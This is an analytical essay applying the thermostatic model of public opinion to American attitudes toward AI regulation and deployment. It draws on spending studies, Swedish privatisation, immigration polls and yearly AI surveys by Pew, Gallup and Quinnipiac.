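# Thermostatic public opinion and the spread of AI

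## How a thermostatic public works, and what it would mean for AI

Public opinion is thermostatic when people want less of a policy as government supplies more of it, and more as government supplies less. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995) named the pattern in *The Public as Thermostat*, comparing voters to the thermostat that controls a house's heating, and found it in American opinion on defence and social spending. Scholars have since looked for it in other countries and on other subjects.

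AI is a new subject for the theory. Within a few years, companies have put AI into products, workplaces and public services, and governments have begun to write rules for it and, in some cases, to remove them. If opinion on AI is thermostatic, public demand for more rules should ease once strict safety rules are in force, even if the danger is as great as before, and should grow when a government removes rules. People might also react to the technology itself as they react to policy. Each new wave of deployment (the release and use of AI, with the infrastructure that supports it) would then produce some resistance to the next.

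### The room and the formula

A thermostat turns the furnace on when a room is colder than its setting and off once the room has warmed up. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien compare the public to the thermostat and policymakers to the furnace. If the comparison is right, they argue, people should call for change when policy differs from what they want. Policymakers should then move policy toward what people want, and the calls should die down as the gap narrows.

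This requires very little knowledge. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) explains that a person in a cold house only needs to know that it is too cold, without understanding physics or knowing the temperature in degrees.

The formula is a subtraction:

R = P* − P

- P is the policy level, the amount of a policy actually in force.
- P* is the preferred level, the amount the public wants.
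- R is the relative preference: whether people want more or less than they now have, and by how much.

R is positive when the public wants more and negative when it wants less. Wlezien and Soroka (2012) point out in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link* that R has a size as well as a direction, unlike a household thermostat, which can only switch the heating on or off. P* is the preference of the median citizen, the one in the middle if everybody lined up from those who want least to those who want most. Some people want more than others, but P* does not require them to have a figure in mind, and Wlezien thought the idea that they do was close to absurd.

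In terms of year-to-year changes, the formula is ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP, where Δ means "change in". The thermostatic response is the part of the change in R that comes from a change in P. When policy rises and nothing else changes, R falls.

Researchers cannot just put numbers into this. They rarely observe P*, and a poll in percentages shares no scale with a budget in dollars. So Wlezien and Soroka estimate a looser version:

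R = a + b₁P + b₂W + e

Here W stands for measurable things that should affect P*, a is a constant, and e is what the equation doesn't explain. For American defence spending, Wlezien used the public's dislike of the Soviet Union as W, reasoning that a more threatening rival makes people want a larger army. The public is thermostatic if b₁ is negative.

How negative b₁ is depends on salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics. On subjects that few people care about, b₁ may be close to zero because hardly anyone notices what government does. Wlezien and Soroka also expect a weaker response in federal countries, where several governments act at once and people struggle to tell which one is doing what. Both conditions matter for AI in the United States, where state and federal governments have moved policy in different directions.

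In a companion equation for the government's response, the change in policy depends on the previous year's R and on which party governs. A public can be thermostatic even if this equation doesn't hold and politicians ignore public opinion.

### What survey questions measure

Pollsters usually ask people whether government is doing too much, too little or about the right amount. The General Social Survey in the United States has included questions of this kind about various types of spending since 1973. Pollsters almost never ask how much of a policy people want, and few respondents could put a figure on the right defence budget, let alone the right amount of AI regulation. "Too little" only makes sense by comparison with what government does now, so the answers measure R. A person whose views have stayed the same may therefore answer differently after policy changes.

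Researchers summarize the answers as net support, the percentage wanting more minus the percentage wanting less. This measure leaves out everyone who says "about right". In the spending surveys that Wlezien used, between a quarter and a half of respondents gave that answer, and they ranged from people who almost wanted more to people who almost wanted less.

Questions about concern, such as whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI, don't measure R because they don't refer to a level of policy. Someone who is deeply worried about AI can think the present rules are about right, and someone who enjoys using chatbots every day can still want government to inspect them. A new law need not change either person's answer. Concern may well push P* upward, which makes it useful evidence about P*, but a rise in concern doesn't show that R has risen.

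Support for a particular bill is also a poor measure of whether people want more or less government action. Wlezien notes in a London School of Economics blog post that a significant share of opponents of President Obama's health reform wanted a larger government role in health care. Opposition to an AI bill could likewise come partly from people who find it too weak.

Questions about pace are harder to classify. The Donut's *AI backlash is building across America* (2026) cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 71% of Americans said AI development is moving too fast. This is a relative question, since respondents have to compare the actual pace with the pace they want. But it is about how fast the technology is developing, not about the rules for it or how much of it is in use. Someone could be content with the amount of AI in use today and still say "too fast".

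Even a well-made "more or less" question has an unreliable zero point. Majorities of Americans say that government spends too little on "the poor" and too much on "welfare". Respondents can also ask for more without giving anything up, and support for the status quo grows when pollsters mention the taxes or cuts that would pay for an increase. Positive net support for AI regulation therefore does not prove that P* is above P. Wlezien warns that in some fields the answers have no connection with current policy. That seems to be a risk for AI, where the rules are new and probably few people could name one.

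Changes in people's answers over time are a better guide than the level of those answers. If answers shift against policy year after year, people must have some idea of what policy is. But a lack of movement can also mislead, because relative preference (R) stays flat when the preferred level (P*) and policy (P) rise together. Soroka (2017) found this in American attitudes to welfare spending. Relative answers suggested no growth in demand over forty years, but estimates of the preferred level, with the effect of policy removed, had risen.

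### A worked example

Suppose a scale of AI regulation runs from 0 (no rules specific to AI) to 100 (an outright ban). The median citizen wants 60 and the law provides 40, so R = 60 − 40 = 20. The legislature then passes a law that makes developers test their models before release, which raises regulation to 50. R falls to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much regulation is right.

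Some months later an AI system causes a serious accident, and the median citizen now wants 75. The law still stands at 50, so R rises to 25. That is higher than before the law passed, even though policy is now stricter.

The law is still holding demand for more regulation down by 10 points, because the accident would have taken R to 35 if the legislature had done nothing. An analyst with only the polls and the statute book might wrongly conclude that the law had given people a taste for more regulation. The thermostatic claim is about a law's effect with other things equal, and here the accident also raised demand.

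To see what a pollster would measure in this example, suppose the country has five citizens, whose preferred levels of regulation are 30, 45, 60, 70 and 80. With regulation at 40, four of them want more and one wants less, so net support is 80% minus 20%, or +60. The law raises regulation to 50, so the citizen at 45 now wants less, and net support drops to +20. The accident then adds 15 to everyone's preferred level, so four citizens again want more, and net support returns to +60. R has risen from 20 to 25, but net support is the same at the end as at the start. The direction of change in a poll is more reliable than its size.

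In practice, an accident often prompts a law, so the public's preferred level of regulation (P*) and the actual level (P) rise within months of each other. An annual survey measures only the difference between them.

### Reacting to regulation, reacting to deployment

In the example, P was regulation, a policy that legislatures, agencies and courts decide. AI deployment depends mostly on firms and their customers. Wlezien's 2026 essay *On Policy Responsiveness* separates what governments decide and deliver from outcomes, meaning conditions in the world. Government largely controls some outcomes, such as access to abortion, but other forces usually have much more influence over outcomes such as economic growth. The spread of AI looks more like economic growth in this respect.

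Government still influences how widely AI is deployed. In December 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order against state AI laws, telling officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. The order was an attempt at preemption, the use of federal power to stop states from making their own rules. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) describes it as a victory for industry lobbyists who wanted no constraints on deployment. To the extent that such an order works, it both reduces regulation and allows more deployment.

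The best defence for extending the thermostatic model from policy to deployment is that people can see chatbots, data centres and driverless cars far more easily than they can see a statute. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists grievances about lost jobs, higher electricity rates, the further enrichment of the wealthy and damage to the environment, all of which are conditions rather than policies. Wlezien allows that people may judge policy partly by conditions when they can observe the conditions but cannot easily observe the policy.

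Studies of other issues have found that opinion responds to conditions as well as to policy. Buchanan (2023), in *Pollution and the public*, tracked opinion, policy and air quality in 319 American localities and found that opinion reacted to both statewide policy and local air pollution. Immigration is a closer parallel to AI because it too has a policy side and a visible flow. *Public responsiveness and the macro origins of immigration opinions across Western Europe* reports that opinion responds thermostatically to immigration policy and that, separately, larger inflows of foreigners other than asylum seekers make opinion more restrictive. Dennison and Kustov (2024) extend the idea, suggesting that a shift towards favourable views of immigration in reaction to anti-immigration parties could count as thermostatic, with people responding to the state of the party system and of society.

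There are serious objections to applying the thermostatic model to AI, though. No obvious mechanism makes deployment respond to public opinion. A legislature that ignores demand for more spending may lose votes, but an AI company answers to customers and investors, and a citizen who wants less AI is often also a customer whose use adds to deployment. Deployment also lacks a natural unit. Defence spending is measured in dollars, but "more AI" could mean cancer screening, hiring software or a nearby data centre, and people may want more of one and less of another.

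Another possible explanation for the immigration result is that a larger inflow raises the amount of border control people want. By the same logic, more AI deployment would raise P* for regulation, and there would be no need for a second thermostat for deployment. Justifying one would take evidence that demand for deployment itself falls as deployment grows and recovers when deployment slows.

The model predicts that the share of people asking for more rules falls after government tightens them and rises after government loosens them, provided people notice. It also predicts that the share wanting AI to slow down grows as AI spreads and shrinks during a lull in deployment. These predictions interact because people who want less AI have few ways to get it other than asking for rules. If a country loosens its rules while firms deploy faster, both changes should raise demand for regulation,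 and polls alone cannot show how much each contributed. A country that tightens its rules during rapid deployment is more informative, because the tightening should lower demand for further rules while the deployment raises it.

### Rival explanations

Opinion on AI could move for reasons that have nothing to do with a thermostat. Four are plausible enough to set beside it.

| Account | As deployment grows | When government changes the rules | Telltale observation |
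|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic response | Demand for further deployment falls | Demand for more rules falls after tightening, rises after loosening | Opinion turns round when policy or deployment does |
| Rising fear of AI (P* moves) | Demand for rules follows accidents and alarming news, whatever the level of use | Any effect is small beside the effect of events | Jumps after incidents, with law and use unchanged |
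| Growing familiarity (positive feedback) | People want more AI | People get used to the rules and want to keep or extend them | The same individuals warm to AI after they start using it |
| Lasting cultural trend | Opinion drifts one way for decades | No turn in either direction | Younger generations differ from older ones and stay different as they age |
| People following their party | No common direction | Voters move towards their own party's position | Democrats and Republicans move apart after leaders take sides |

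Rising fear is the hardest explanation to separate from a thermostat, because a moving P* is already part of the formula. After a failed prediction, anyone can rescue the model by claiming that P* must have gone up. Researchers can prevent this only by choosing in advance a separate measure of what moves P*, as Wlezien did with the Soviet Union. For AI, the candidates include counts of reported accidents, the volume of alarming news coverage and polls on concern. The polls would work in a test about regulation but not in one about deployment, where concern may be the reaction the researcher is trying to explain.

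Measuring how familiarity with AI affects people's opinions of it requires surveying the same people repeatedly. Comparing users with non-users at one point in time is misleading, because people who like AI tend to start using it first.

A cultural trend takes the longest to identify. Atkinson and colleagues give the examples of attitudes to race, women's equality and gay rights, which moved in one direction for decades as individuals changed their minds and younger generations replaced older ones. AI surveys cover a much shorter period, and a lasting trend in its third year looks the same as a rise in fear. Schiff, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, point to the lack of longitudinal data, which come from asking the same questions over many years.

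If people follow their parties, Democrats and Republicans should move apart, whereas a thermostatic public should move roughly together, even if people merely infer the direction of policy from the president's party. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (The Algorithmic Bridge, 2026) reports a recent example from the Marquette Law School Poll in Wisconsin. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of the state's voters who said that the costs of large data centres outweigh the benefits rose from 55% to 70%. It rose from 56% to 85% among Democrats and only from 53% to 55% among Republicans. This split is consistent with party following, but the share also rose from 55% to 76% among independents, who have no party leaders to follow. The poll is also limited as a test of the thermostatic theory, because a question about costs and benefits does not measure R, and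 two readings four months apart cannot show whether opinion would turn back if construction slowed.

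## Evidence for thermostatic opinion outside AI

To test whether opinion reverses when policy does, researchers need a poll question repeated over many years and a good record of what government did each year. Both exist for American public spending, so most research on the thermostatic model concerns budgets. A Swedish experiment on private welfare services and the recent swing in American opinion on immigration are closer to the case of AI.

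### Defence spending

Wlezien's original study used the General Social Survey's questions about spending on defence, welfare, health, education, the environment and big cities. The answers run from 1973 to 1991, with other polls filling the gaps in 1979 and 1981. Budget records in matching categories start only in 1976, so the regressions cover 1977 to 1991, or 15 yearly changes in opinion.

For each year, Wlezien compared the change in net support with the percentage change in appropriations, after inflation. Appropriations are the sums that Congress authorises, which agencies may not spend until later. The result for defence was:

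change in net support = 11.53 + 0.66D + 0.60L − 2.70A

- A is the percentage change in defence appropriations.
- D is this year's change in net dislike of the Soviet Union, the percentage of Americans who disliked the country minus the percentage who liked it.
- L is the previous year's change in net dislike.

Suppose feelings about the Soviet Union have been steady for two years, so D and L are both zero, and Congress raises defence appropriations by 10%. The predicted change in net support is 11.53 − 27.0, or about −15.5 points. If net support stood at +20 before the increase, it would fall to about +4.5. Net dislike of the Soviet Union would have to rise by 23 points in the same year to cancel the drop.

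The constant of 11.53 means that if Congress froze the defence budget and the Soviet threat stayed the same, net support for more spending would still rise by 11.5 points in a year. Wlezien calculates that appropriations had to grow by about 4.3% a year after inflation to keep net support level. With a 3% increase, net support would therefore still rise by about 3 points, even though the increase itself pushed support down.

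With only fifteen observations, one unusual period alone could produce a result like this. Wlezien checked by leaving out 1981 and 1982, when appropriations grew fastest, and the coefficient shrank only from −2.70 to −2.46. Adding three earlier years gave −2.26. The equation accounts for 84% of the variation in yearly opinion change, but its predictions typically miss by about 7 points.

An earlier study by Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett found no such reaction. Wlezien thinks this is because they averaged all the polls taken in a calendar year, whereas people had mostly reacted to a year's defence budget by the previous December, soon after Congress decided it. If he is right, the public responds within months, and a badly timed survey can miss the response.

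### Social spending

Wlezien found a much weaker response when he applied the same method to the five social programmes. Here he used economic optimism as a proxy for the preferred level of spending, because Americans tend to want more social spending when they expect the economy to do well. In a pooled estimate for all five programmes, the coefficient on each programme's own appropriations was −0.03, too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. When he estimated the programmes separately, only welfare had a reliable response, with a coefficient of −0.14.

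People did respond to total social spending. When Wlezien replaced each programme's budget with the combined budget for all five, the coefficient was −0.18 and statistically reliable. A 10% rise in total social appropriations leaves net support for a typical programme 1.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been, which is a fifteenth of the effect for defence. Wlezien suggests that people pick up general news, such as that President Reagan cut social programmes, without learning which budgets he cut.

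Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, extended the analysis to 2019 and examined why American opinions on education, the environment, health and welfare tend to rise and fall together. People might be reacting to each area's budget, social spending as a whole, the president's party or the economy, so the regressions for 1976 to 2019 included all four, along with the previous level of opinion.

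Total social spending again mattered more than spending on the particular area. An extra $100 billion of total spending, at 2012 prices, lowered net support by about 2.4 points (a coefficient of −24.33 per trillion dollars). The coefficient for an area's own spending was also negative, but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Having a Democrat in the White House lowered net support by a further 3.1 points, about as much as $146 billion of extra spending. Controlling for the president's party shrank the total spending coefficient only slightly, to −21.05, so people were doing more than guessing at spending from the president's party.

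As the country's gross domestic product (GDP) rose, people wanted more social spending, so net support would have climbed steadily if spending had stayed the same. The thermostatic response appears only after controlling for GDP. When Van Hauwaert and colleagues removed GDP from the model, the coefficient on spending turned positive, at 2.78.

That sensitivity weakens the result. GDP and total social spending had a correlation of 0.95, so the regression had little independent variation to separate their effects. Using a different stand-in for the preferred level could noticeably change the estimated response. The problem is greater for AI because there is no agreed stand-in.

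Opinion on education spending did not fit the thermostatic pattern, as it had no reliable relationship with the education budget, total social spending, GDP or the president's party. One possible reason is that states and localities pay for most American schooling, so the federal budget is a poor guide to what schools receive. Opinion on environment and health spending responded most clearly to total spending, and opinion on welfare spending showed some sign of responding to the welfare budget, as it had in 1995.

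### The spread of private welfare services in Sweden

In Sweden, private organisations run many taxpayer-funded schools, care homes and health services. Their growth resembles AI deployment in that companies supply the service and people choose whether to use it, though the law decides who may provide it. *The welfare reality check* (Bendz and Oskarson, 2020) tested whether learning how far private provision has spread makes people want less of it.

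The study used an online panel run by the University of Gothenburg. About 1,060 people read facts about the share of users in private services, and a comparison group of about 930 did not. Both groups then rated whether people should have more or fewer opportunities to choose private providers, on a nine-point scale where 5 meant no change and higher scores meant more opportunities.

| Service | What the facts described | Average without facts | Average with facts | Difference |
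|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | Growth in private provision | 4.30 | 4.08 | −0.22 |
| Homes for the elderly | Growth in private provision | 5.57 | 5.16 | −0.41 |
| Hospitals | A stable private share | 5.01 | 4.98 | −0.03 |
| Homes for disabled people | A stable private share | 5.57 | 4.93 | −0.64 |

The thermostatic model predicts a fall for schools and homes for the elderly and no change for the other two services, and it was right about three of the four. The exception was homes for disabled people, which saw the largest fall even though private provision had not grown. Bendz and Oskarson suspect that few people knew much about these homes and that the size of the private share surprised them. If so, people were still comparing the private share they wanted with the one they thought existed, but they were wrong about the latter until they read the facts. This is a guess, because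 nobody asked participants beforehand how large they thought the private share was.

People on the left became less favourable to further privatisation after reading about its extent, while people on the right did not change their views. Bendz and Oskarson explain that privatisation had already gone further than the left wanted, so learning its extent gave them a reason to ask for less. The right had largely got what it wanted and had no reason to ask for a change. The views of those furthest to the left also changed little, probably because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

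The explanation for the right is incomplete. Under the formula, relative preference (R) falls for everyone who learns that the policy level (P) is higher than they thought, including people who still want more. A conservative who wants half of all care homes to be private, and who thought the share was 10%, should want a smaller increase after learning that it is 20%. People on the right may already have known the facts, or they may think anyone who wants a private provider should be able to choose one, in which case no share is too high.

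Whatever the reason, the facts widened the gap between left and right without any cues from politicians. That complicates one of the tests for AI. When Democrats turn against data centres faster than Republicans, as they did in Wisconsin, they may be following their leaders, but they may also be reacting to the same construction while wanting less of it than Republicans do.

The effects were small, at most about two-thirds of a point on a nine-point scale, and came from volunteers who answered straight after reading the facts. Random assignment is an advantage over the spending studies, because apart from the information, the two groups differed only by chance. But the experiment did not test whether demand for private provision recovers when private provision shrinks, which the thermostatic model also predicts.

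### Britain, the United States and Canada

In a 2004 working paper, Soroka and Wlezien compared Britain, the United States and Canada to test their idea that federalism weakens the thermostatic response. The central government made most spending decisions in Britain, the American states shared power with the federal government, and the provinces ran most of Canada's major social programmes. Soroka and Wlezien therefore expected the strongest response in Britain and the weakest in Canada.

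Soroka and Wlezien found that in Britain, a £1 billion increase in defence spending, about 4%, lowered net support by 15 points. In the United States, a $10 billion increase, about 3.3%, lowered it by 2.1 points. The British response per 1% of extra spending was therefore roughly six times the American one. Britons also reacted against spending increases on health, education and, less reliably, roads. Americans reacted in all six areas studied. In Canada, the response was reliable in only two of the five domestic areas, welfare and the environment, and the evidence on defence depended on how they set up the model.

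Social budgets tend to move together, so a reaction to total social spending can look like a reaction to each part. This is why a reaction in every American area is compatible with the 1995 finding that the public did not respond separately to most social programmes. Soroka and Wlezien separated the portion of each budget that moved with the others from the portion that moved independently. Americans clearly responded to the independent portion for welfare, but not for education or the environment. Britons responded to it for both health and education. Canadians responded to it only for welfare, though they reacted to the general trend in social spending in all four areas tested.

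Federalism is a sensible explanation for the ranking, but three countries are too few to establish it. The countries differ in other ways, and their surveys cover different periods. The British surveys stop in 1995, and most of the Canadian ones start in 1984. Each regression used 14 to 26 yearly observations, some of which Soroka and Wlezien estimated from neighbouring years because data were missing. They report that filling these gaps mostly made the results look more reliable.

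### The immigration swing of 2024 to 2026

Opinion on immigration has recently moved so far that the change is visible without a regression, unlike the small movements that budget studies detect in noisy data. Since 1965, Gallup has asked Americans whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level. The table uses the figures Gallup (2026) published for recent years and adds net support for more immigration.

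| Year | Increase | Present level | Decrease | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34% | 36% | 28% | +6 |
| 2021 | 33% | 35% | 31% | +2 |
| 2022 | 27% | 31% | 38% | −11 |
| 2023 | 26% | 31% | 41% | −15 |
| 2024 | 16% | 25% | 55% | −39 |
| 2025 | 26% | 38% | 30% | −4 |
| 2026 | 31% | 35% | 29% | +2 |

Demand for less immigration grew throughout Joe Biden's presidency and fell sharply within five months of Donald Trump's return to office. Axios' *Americans warm to immigration as Trump ramps up deportations* (2025) reported that, after several months of decline, unauthorised border crossings had fallen earlier that year to their lowest level in decades. The 25-point fall in the share wanting less immigration is far too large to be sampling error, which was about 4 points either way in the 2026 poll. The small movements between 2025 and 2026 could be chance.

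Demand for stricter policy also fell. The share of Americans who favoured hiring significantly more Border Patrol agents dropped from 76% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 and 49% in 2026. This question fits the original model better than the question about the level of immigration, because it asks about something government does. The question about the level of immigration is closer to asking people whether they want more or less AI in use.

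Republicans moved furthest, with the share who wanted less immigration falling from 88% in 2024 to 48% in 2026. Following the party's lead doesn't easily explain this, since the Trump administration was still pressing for strict enforcement. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* suggests that some Republicans softened their views because they felt the problem was being addressed. It also mentions the change of president and shifts in political messaging. Republicans who heard their leaders declare the border secure could have become less worried without knowing anything about crossings or enforcement.

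These influences changed within months of each other, so the series cannot separate a reaction to policy from a reaction to the number of arrivals or to the party in power. It does show that opinion about a visible flow can reverse quickly, unlike a lasting cultural trend. But there is also a trend beneath the swings, with 6% of Americans wanting more immigration in 1993 and 31% in 2026, so the public has not been returning to a fixed preferred level.

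The results also support distinguishing general attitudes from relative preferences. Between 2025 and 2026, the share calling immigration a good thing for the country fell from 79% to 73%, while the share wanting more immigration rose from 26% to 31%. The changes are small, but a pollster who asked only the first question would have reported that support for immigration was falling.

### Mixed results in research on policy feedback

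These examples could be selected successes. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) reviewed 65 published studies of policy feedback, which is the effect of existing policies on politics and the public. The effects varied widely between studies and were larger for political participation and engagement than for other outcomes.

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "policy feedback" for effects on both political participation and opinion. A study of whether a pension makes retired people more likely to vote, for example, does not measure whether they want a bigger pension. A larger effect on participation than on opinion is therefore not evidence against the thermostatic model.

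Spending can also affect public opinion in opposite directions over different periods. Citizens of a country that has spent heavily on welfare for decades may favour a large welfare state but ask for less spending when this year's budget goes up. In *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness*, a comparison of 24 countries, Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien allowed for both effects. They included each country's average welfare spending from 1990 to 2006, which they expected to raise support, separately from current spending, which they expected to lower it. A study that included only one of these measures could find a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect.

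The objection still has some force. Wlezien wrote or co-wrote every regression study described here, and the Swedish experiment, by a separate team, only partly supported the thermostatic prediction. Wlezien's own work also shows no thermostatic response on some subjects. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect a thermostatic response for AI, but not to assume one.

### When the public responds

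Wlezien found no reliable thermostatic response in opinion on spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration. Opinion on crime spending moved slightly in the predicted direction, with a coefficient of −0.09. Wlezien attributes these weak results to the subjects' low salience compared with defence and the main social programmes.

People who care about a subject still need to be able to find out what government has done before they can respond to it. Better-educated Americans responded more than others to social spending, but the response to defence spending was similar at all levels of education because information was easier to find. In the 24-country comparison, Hiaeshutter-Rice and colleagues found some evidence that people respond to welfare spending where the press is free, and much less where governments restrict the press. The Swedish experiment also fits this pattern, since a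 few facts changed people's answers on three of the four services.

Responsibility for policy also has to be reasonably clear. The Canadian results suggest that when several governments share it, people respond to the general direction of government instead.

AI regulation in the United States does not meet these conditions well. Washington and the states are in conflict over it, and it has no equivalent of the yearly budget figure that made defence spending easy to follow. People could well respond to a general impression that government is strict or lax with AI companies without knowing of any particular law.

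## Has American concern risen with the use of AI?

Americans were more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, and far more of them were using it. Most of the increase in worry came within a single year, before most of the growth in use, so it may not have been a reaction to growing deployment.

### Pew's yearly series

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans each year how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series. The table shows it alongside measures of awareness and use from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). All figures are percentages of US adults. Pew did not always ask about use and concern in the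 same month.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Use ChatGPT | In contact with AI several times a day or more | Heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | – | 28 | 26 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 18 | – | 33 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 23 | 27 | 40 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 34 | 31 | 47 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 44 | 36 | 48 |

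*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Between the two surveys, Pew changed the question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. The new wording should exclude people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so actual growth was probably at least as large as the figures suggest.

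The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, by which time 18% of adults had tried the newly released ChatGPT. Over the next three years, the share using ChatGPT rose by another 26 points, but concern did not change. If concern had kept rising with use at the earlier rate, it would have reached about 72% by 2026.

People's impressions of how often they interact with AI fit the thermostatic pattern even worse. The share who thought they did so at least several times a day was 28% in December 2022 and 22% in February 2024, so it did not rise while concern jumped. It then climbed to 36% while concern stayed flat. Many people use AI without realising it, so this is a poor measure of actual use, but it is still relevant because a thermostatic response depends on what people notice.

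Concern could still be a reaction to deployment if people reacted to the deployment they expected. Someone who decided in 2023 that AI would soon be everywhere had no reason to become alarmed again when it arrived, so concern would jump and then level off. But this version of the theory is hard to test because nobody measured how much AI people expected.

Another possible explanation is that people are reacting to the growth in AI use rather than the amount, since Pew asks about its *increased* use. ChatGPT use grew by 11 points in the year to early 2025 and by 10 points in the year after, so a public that disliked growth would be about equally concerned each year. Concern should then fall if adoption levels off, but adoption has not leveled off yet.

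A plateau could also result from two changes that offset each other, as it did with American opinion on welfare spending. Americans may want more AI than they did in 2023 and also have more of it. But Pew's series shows no sign that they want more. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 11% in 2024 to 9% in 2026.

### The middle answer and the age groups

More than a third of Americans choose "equally concerned and excited", which could mask large changes in opinion. The jump in concern was still visible, as the middle answer lost 10 points and the excited answer lost 5. Since then, the middle answer has stayed between 36% and 38%, and the gap between the concerned and the excited has stayed between 40 and 43 points.

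The question does miss changes of intensity. A person who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer in both years. It also misses people who swap places, and when the results are split by age, it turns out that many did. These are the percentages more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
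| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65+ | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. National concern plateaued partly because these changes offset each other. Sampling errors are larger for age groups than for the whole sample, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell three years in a row.

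Something about being young, such as looking for a first job, probably explains the growth in young people's concern better than their use of AI does. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, against 28% of those aged 50 and over. But concern rose by only 3 points among people aged 30 to 49, who use AI more often than those under 30. In the summer wave of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 46% of people aged 30 to 49 had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 37% of those under 30.

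### Polls that ask about harm

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

This is hard to explain as a reaction to the use of AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT nearly doubled, while the share who believed AI does more harm than good fell by 9 points. Over the following year, use rose again and the belief in harm rose by 8 points. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose by 10 points in two years to 31%, according to Bentley-Gallup (2025), then slipped to 27% in 2026. Anyone who looked at the figures available in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that Americans were getting used to AI.

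The Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded these changes from April 2025 to March 2026:

- "More harm" rose from 44% to 55%.
- "More good" fell from 38% to 34%.
- The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%.

Much of the increase may therefore have come from people making up their minds. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%, which matches Gallup's increase over roughly the same period. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good in September 2026, so the increase had stopped by then.

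Quinnipiac also asked people how much AI affects their day-to-day lives. The share answering "a lot" was 21% in both April 2025 and March 2026, and the share answering "not at all" rose slightly, from 14% to 17%. Yet more people were using AI, with the share who had used it to research a topic rising from 37% to 51%. Americans became more negative about AI without reporting that it affected their own lives more. If they were reacting to deployment, they were reacting to deployment elsewhere, in other people's workplaces or in the news.

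Pew's figure moved by only 2 points from 2025 to 2026, likely because its question measures something different from Gallup's. People who already felt more concerned than excited in 2025 could not report greater concern on Pew's scale, but they could still change their minds about whether AI does more harm than good. Pew's middle answer cannot explain the difference between the polls, because Gallup offers one too, and the share choosing Gallup's fell from 57% to 52%.

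A few other series cover parts of the same period. Since 2020, Research!America (2026), an alliance that campaigns for medical research, has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's risks and one about its benefits, and a growing share have chosen the risks. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that between April and August 2025, more people came to believe that AI is having a negative impact on the world. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports mixed views, with trends similar to those in its 2022 survey.

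Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, found the opposite trend. The share of the public who expect AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in autumn 2025 to 70% in April 2026.

That level looks very odd beside Pew's February 2026 survey, in which only 16% of Americans expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be positive, while 31% expected equal good and harm and 13% were unsure. Even if everyone in the last two groups had called AI a net positive when pressed to choose, the total would be only 60%. Differences in the time horizons, the samples or the other questions in each survey may explain some of the gap. Just Capital's increase could still be real, but the gap shows that the level in a single survey means little.

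### Samples and wording

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys on AI that draw their samples at random, as the best polls do. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers, while Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos use online panels whose members they recruited at random, mostly by post. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, though the size of the gap depended heavily on whether the survey offered a middle answer.

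Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll suggested that a fifth of American adults under 30 considered the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% of that age group agreed when Pew put the question to its own randomly recruited panel.

YouGov, whose polls for *The Economist* supply many of the headlines about AI, pays members of an opt-in panel to answer its surveys. These people may well differ from the public in their use of AI. If this bias stays the same size, it distorts the levels YouGov reports but not the changes from year to year, so the trends deserve more trust. Our World in Data counts two of YouGov's twice-yearly trackers among the few sources that allow comparisons over time.

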